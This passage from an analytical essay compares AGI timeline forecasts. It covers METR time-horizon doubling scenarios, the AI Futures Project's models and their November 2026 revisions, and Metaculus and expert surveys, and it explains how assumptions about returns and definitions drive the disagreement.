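or simply *nd* months if *q* is 1.

| Assumption | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- |
| Every doubling takes 89 days | 1.8 years |
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 2.5 years |
| Every doubling takes 196 days | 4.0 years |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 1.8 years |
| 4 months at first, then 10% more each time | 3.4 years |
| 4 months at first, then 30% more each time | 6.6 years |

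All three constant doubling times are published estimates of METR's trend. If we count from February 2026, the assumptions in the table give dates from the end of 2027 to autumn 2032.

The example is only illustrative, and a 2,000-hour horizon on software tasks would not be AGI. A model with that horizon would still fail at half of year-long software projects, and it might be unable to run a school or argue a case in court. Requiring more reliability also pushes the date back. Todd gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about one hour. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about 11 doublings, or 3.7 years at four months each, instead of 2.5 years.

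The choice of target and the assumption about returns also affect each other. The next table again starts from 12 hours, with the first doubling taking four months.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | 200 hours | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% shorter | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| The same | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10% longer | 1.6 years | 3.4 years | 5.9 years |
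| 30% longer | 2.1 years | 6.6 years | 17.3 years |

Forecasts by optimists and pessimists about returns differ by less than a year if the target is close, but by 15 years if it is far away. Someone who expects doublings to keep getting shorter has little reason to argue about the target, because even a hundredfold increase in it adds only about a year to the forecast.

### Curves that bend upward

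The best-known forecasts that rely on shrinking doubling times come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that published the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach several milestones, starting with the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates the effective compute needed to reach that milestone, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are.

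To get from METR's measurements to that amount, the model needs a parameter for how much easier or harder each further doubling of the time horizon becomes. One user of the December 2025 version set it to 1, which means every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. With that setting, the model predicted that the automated coder would not arrive until 2042. That date also depends on the group's expectation that computing power and staff will grow more slowly, but the parameter clearly has a large effect.

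Two arguments support a curve that bends upward. First, Todd reports a common view that a model needs general skills in planning and correcting errors to complete tasks that take several weeks, and that the same skills should then let it complete tasks that take several months. Second, a system as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if one ever arrives, the time horizon of AI systems must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

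A reader of Todd's essay objects that the first argument would also apply to people. A junior developer who can complete a feature in several weeks doesn't automatically become as good as a senior one at planning a years-long project. Longer projects involve different decisions, such as how to divide up a large program, so experience with short ones may not be enough. The second argument is sound but doesn't help predict the date, since the curve could bend upward in 2027 or in 2060.

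A physicist who writes under the name titotal criticised the mathematics of the original *AI 2027* forecast in 2025. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. A model with a horizon of 12 seconds would reach 2,000 hours in 2.9 years, only about a year after a model that starts at 12 hours. If every doubling took four months, the gap would be nearly four years. A forecast with this curve therefore depends more on the assumed shrinkage than on any measurement of what current models can do. Defenders can answer that the shrinkage applies only above a certain level of skill, but then they have to show that models have reached that level.

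The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that it's unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement about the curve can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI, the forecast is that the extra 0.6 will double at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder. This avoids the problem of an infinite horizon, but it still assumes a constant doubling time.

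The group's dates have moved in both directions. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the original scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%. At 65%, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario placed within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

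### What other forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has two long-running questions on the subject. The easier one requires a single "weakly general" system that can, among other things, do well on a conversation test and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a system that can pass a stricter conversation test, do well in academic subjects and programming, and control a robot that assembles a model car. In July 2026 the median predicted dates were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

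The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. An expert who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. For superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions, the corresponding date was 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

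In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about two milestones and told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not how soon employers would adopt it.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Target | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including the robot test | October 2032 |
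| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The 69 years between the last two rows can't reflect a real difference in difficulty, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents to AI Impacts' first survey also expected machines to outperform people at all tasks in 45 years but to automate all jobs in about 120. People evidently give much later dates when they picture whole jobs.

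Answers also varied greatly with where researchers came from. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that first survey, reports an aggregate forecast for human-level machine intelligence of 30 years among respondents from Asia and 74 among those from North America. The survey team used the location of a respondent's undergraduate university as a proxy for origin, and many of the Asian respondents worked elsewhere. Since they all answered the same question and could read the same papers, the 44-year difference suggests that many were guessing and that their median reflects opinion more than evidence.

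The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes plausible scenarios instead of choosing a date. In one, progress slows down or levels off by 2030, for example because data or energy run short. In others, it continues at its current rate, or speeds up dramatically because AI starts to accelerate AI research.

A slowdown would change the shape of a forecast as well as its median. *METR Time Horizons* explains why some people inside AI companies have expected AGI either soon or much later, with less chance of a date in between. Companies are increasing their computing power very quickly, but continuing to do so after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI doesn't arrive during this expansion, the field might need many years of smaller efficiency gains to get there. A single median date doesn't show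 this split between early and late arrival.

The same author finds it suggestive that horizons were growing tenfold a year, and gives a median of about three years to AGI. In a more speculative footnote, he expects models with six-month horizons in early 2028 if that pace continues, followed by broadly human-level ability and then progress beyond it in 2028 or 2029. Todd's spring 2026 estimates show the effect of returns more directly. He expects something like AGI in three to four years if existing trends continue, but thinks it could take one to two if they accelerate.

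### Revisions in November 2026

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without any AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of it before 2029.

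They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. This is AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%. They then try several ways of extrapolating to a superhuman AI researcher.

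| Method | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

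The forecast in the first row is 2027 even without any further speed-up in progress, because the group thinks the target is already close, and returns matter much less when little progress remains to be made. Critics of faster-than-exponential curves therefore can't dismiss the new forecast on that ground alone. They have to dispute how close AI is to replacing researchers, or whether the recent pace will last even a year.

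There are reasons to doubt both. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since several use data or staff opinions from a single company. When a measurement falls in the outer 4% of a model's predictions, either the measurement or the model could be wrong. METR's staff wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, yet filtering the model for runs that match 1.7 attributes the whole discrepancy to the model. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring AI's effect to have been only 1.2 in May, which moved the predicted date later.

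Research taste is the least certain part of the forecast. In the typical run that matched the 1.7, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But ten days after the forecast appeared, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Designing a test is only one kind of research decision, but the result gives little support to the idea that models had reached the median researcher's level two months earlier.

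Other readers of the METR report changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Davidson greatly changed his expectations for automated research but remains less confident than the AI Futures Project about what would follow.

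Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects more alarming statements. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she also called for far more and better evidence. According to the article, most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

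Other evidence gives more reason for caution. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that much of the speed-up came from faster growth in inputs such as spending. The analysis doesn't settle how much AI itself contributed, so it doesn't show that the 1.7 figure is wrong. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't easily check how much other inputs contributed.

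### Returns, definitions and everything else

The two Metaculus questions give the cleanest estimate of how much definitions affect forecasts. About 1,800 people had answered the easier question and 1,900 the harder one on the same site, so the two groups probably overlap heavily and have similar views about returns. Their forecasts are four years apart, partly because of robotics, which most of the other definitions leave out.

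Different definitions can't explain the much larger gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that, before 2028, AI will be better than the best experts at virtually everything. The Institute's median expert expects AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional, which is an easier target, in about 2050. If both groups had used the same definition, they would be even further apart. The experts answered before METR's November reports, which may account for some of the gap. But in August, also before those reports, Kokotajlo already expected a superhuman AI researcher decades before the experts expected AGI.

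Disagreement about returns on the tasks that METR measures probably can't explain all of it either. A forecaster might accept a 12-hour horizon in early 2026 and a first doubling of four months, and treat 2,000 hours, about one working year, as close enough to AGI. To arrive at 2050, they would have to assume that each doubling takes about 70% longer than the one before, so that the seventh takes eight years. The record so far shows no slowdown like that. An expert who says 2050 more likely thinks that AI with a year-long horizon on software tasks would still be a long way from doing every office job well.

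Much of that disagreement therefore concerns abilities that nobody measures well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how its author revised his expectations in 2026 after several new models in a row did better than he expected. But it distinguishes software tasks that are easy to check from other tasks, and tasks that need few new ideas from those that need many. Someone who thinks skill at easily checked tasks that need few new ideas will soon spread to the rest can use the horizon trend to estimate roughly when AGI will arrive. Someone who doesn't has no comparable trend to extrapolate, and may fall back on a round number. Karpathy, for example, bases his estimate that AGI is about a decade away on his experience of how long self-driving took after the first good demonstrations.

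The effect of returns is clearest when forecasters agree on the other assumptions. Todd's two scenarios have the same target and starting point, and their dates differ by about two years. Setting one parameter to 1 in the AI Futures Project's model gives a date of 2042 for the automated coder, more than a decade after the dates the project's researchers gave at the time. The effect is larger in this model because it requires a much longer horizon and assumes slower growth in inputs, so small differences in returns have more time to add up.

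Forecasts give later dates when they include the time it takes to put a system to use. AI Futures asks when a company could do without its human researchers, which might happen inside a laboratory months before the public learns of it. Metaculus's harder question requires a public announcement. A date for widespread job losses would be later still, because employers would have to buy the system, trust it and reorganise their work around it. Two people who agree about returns could therefore give dates years apart if one is forecasting an unreleased model and the other widespread job losses.
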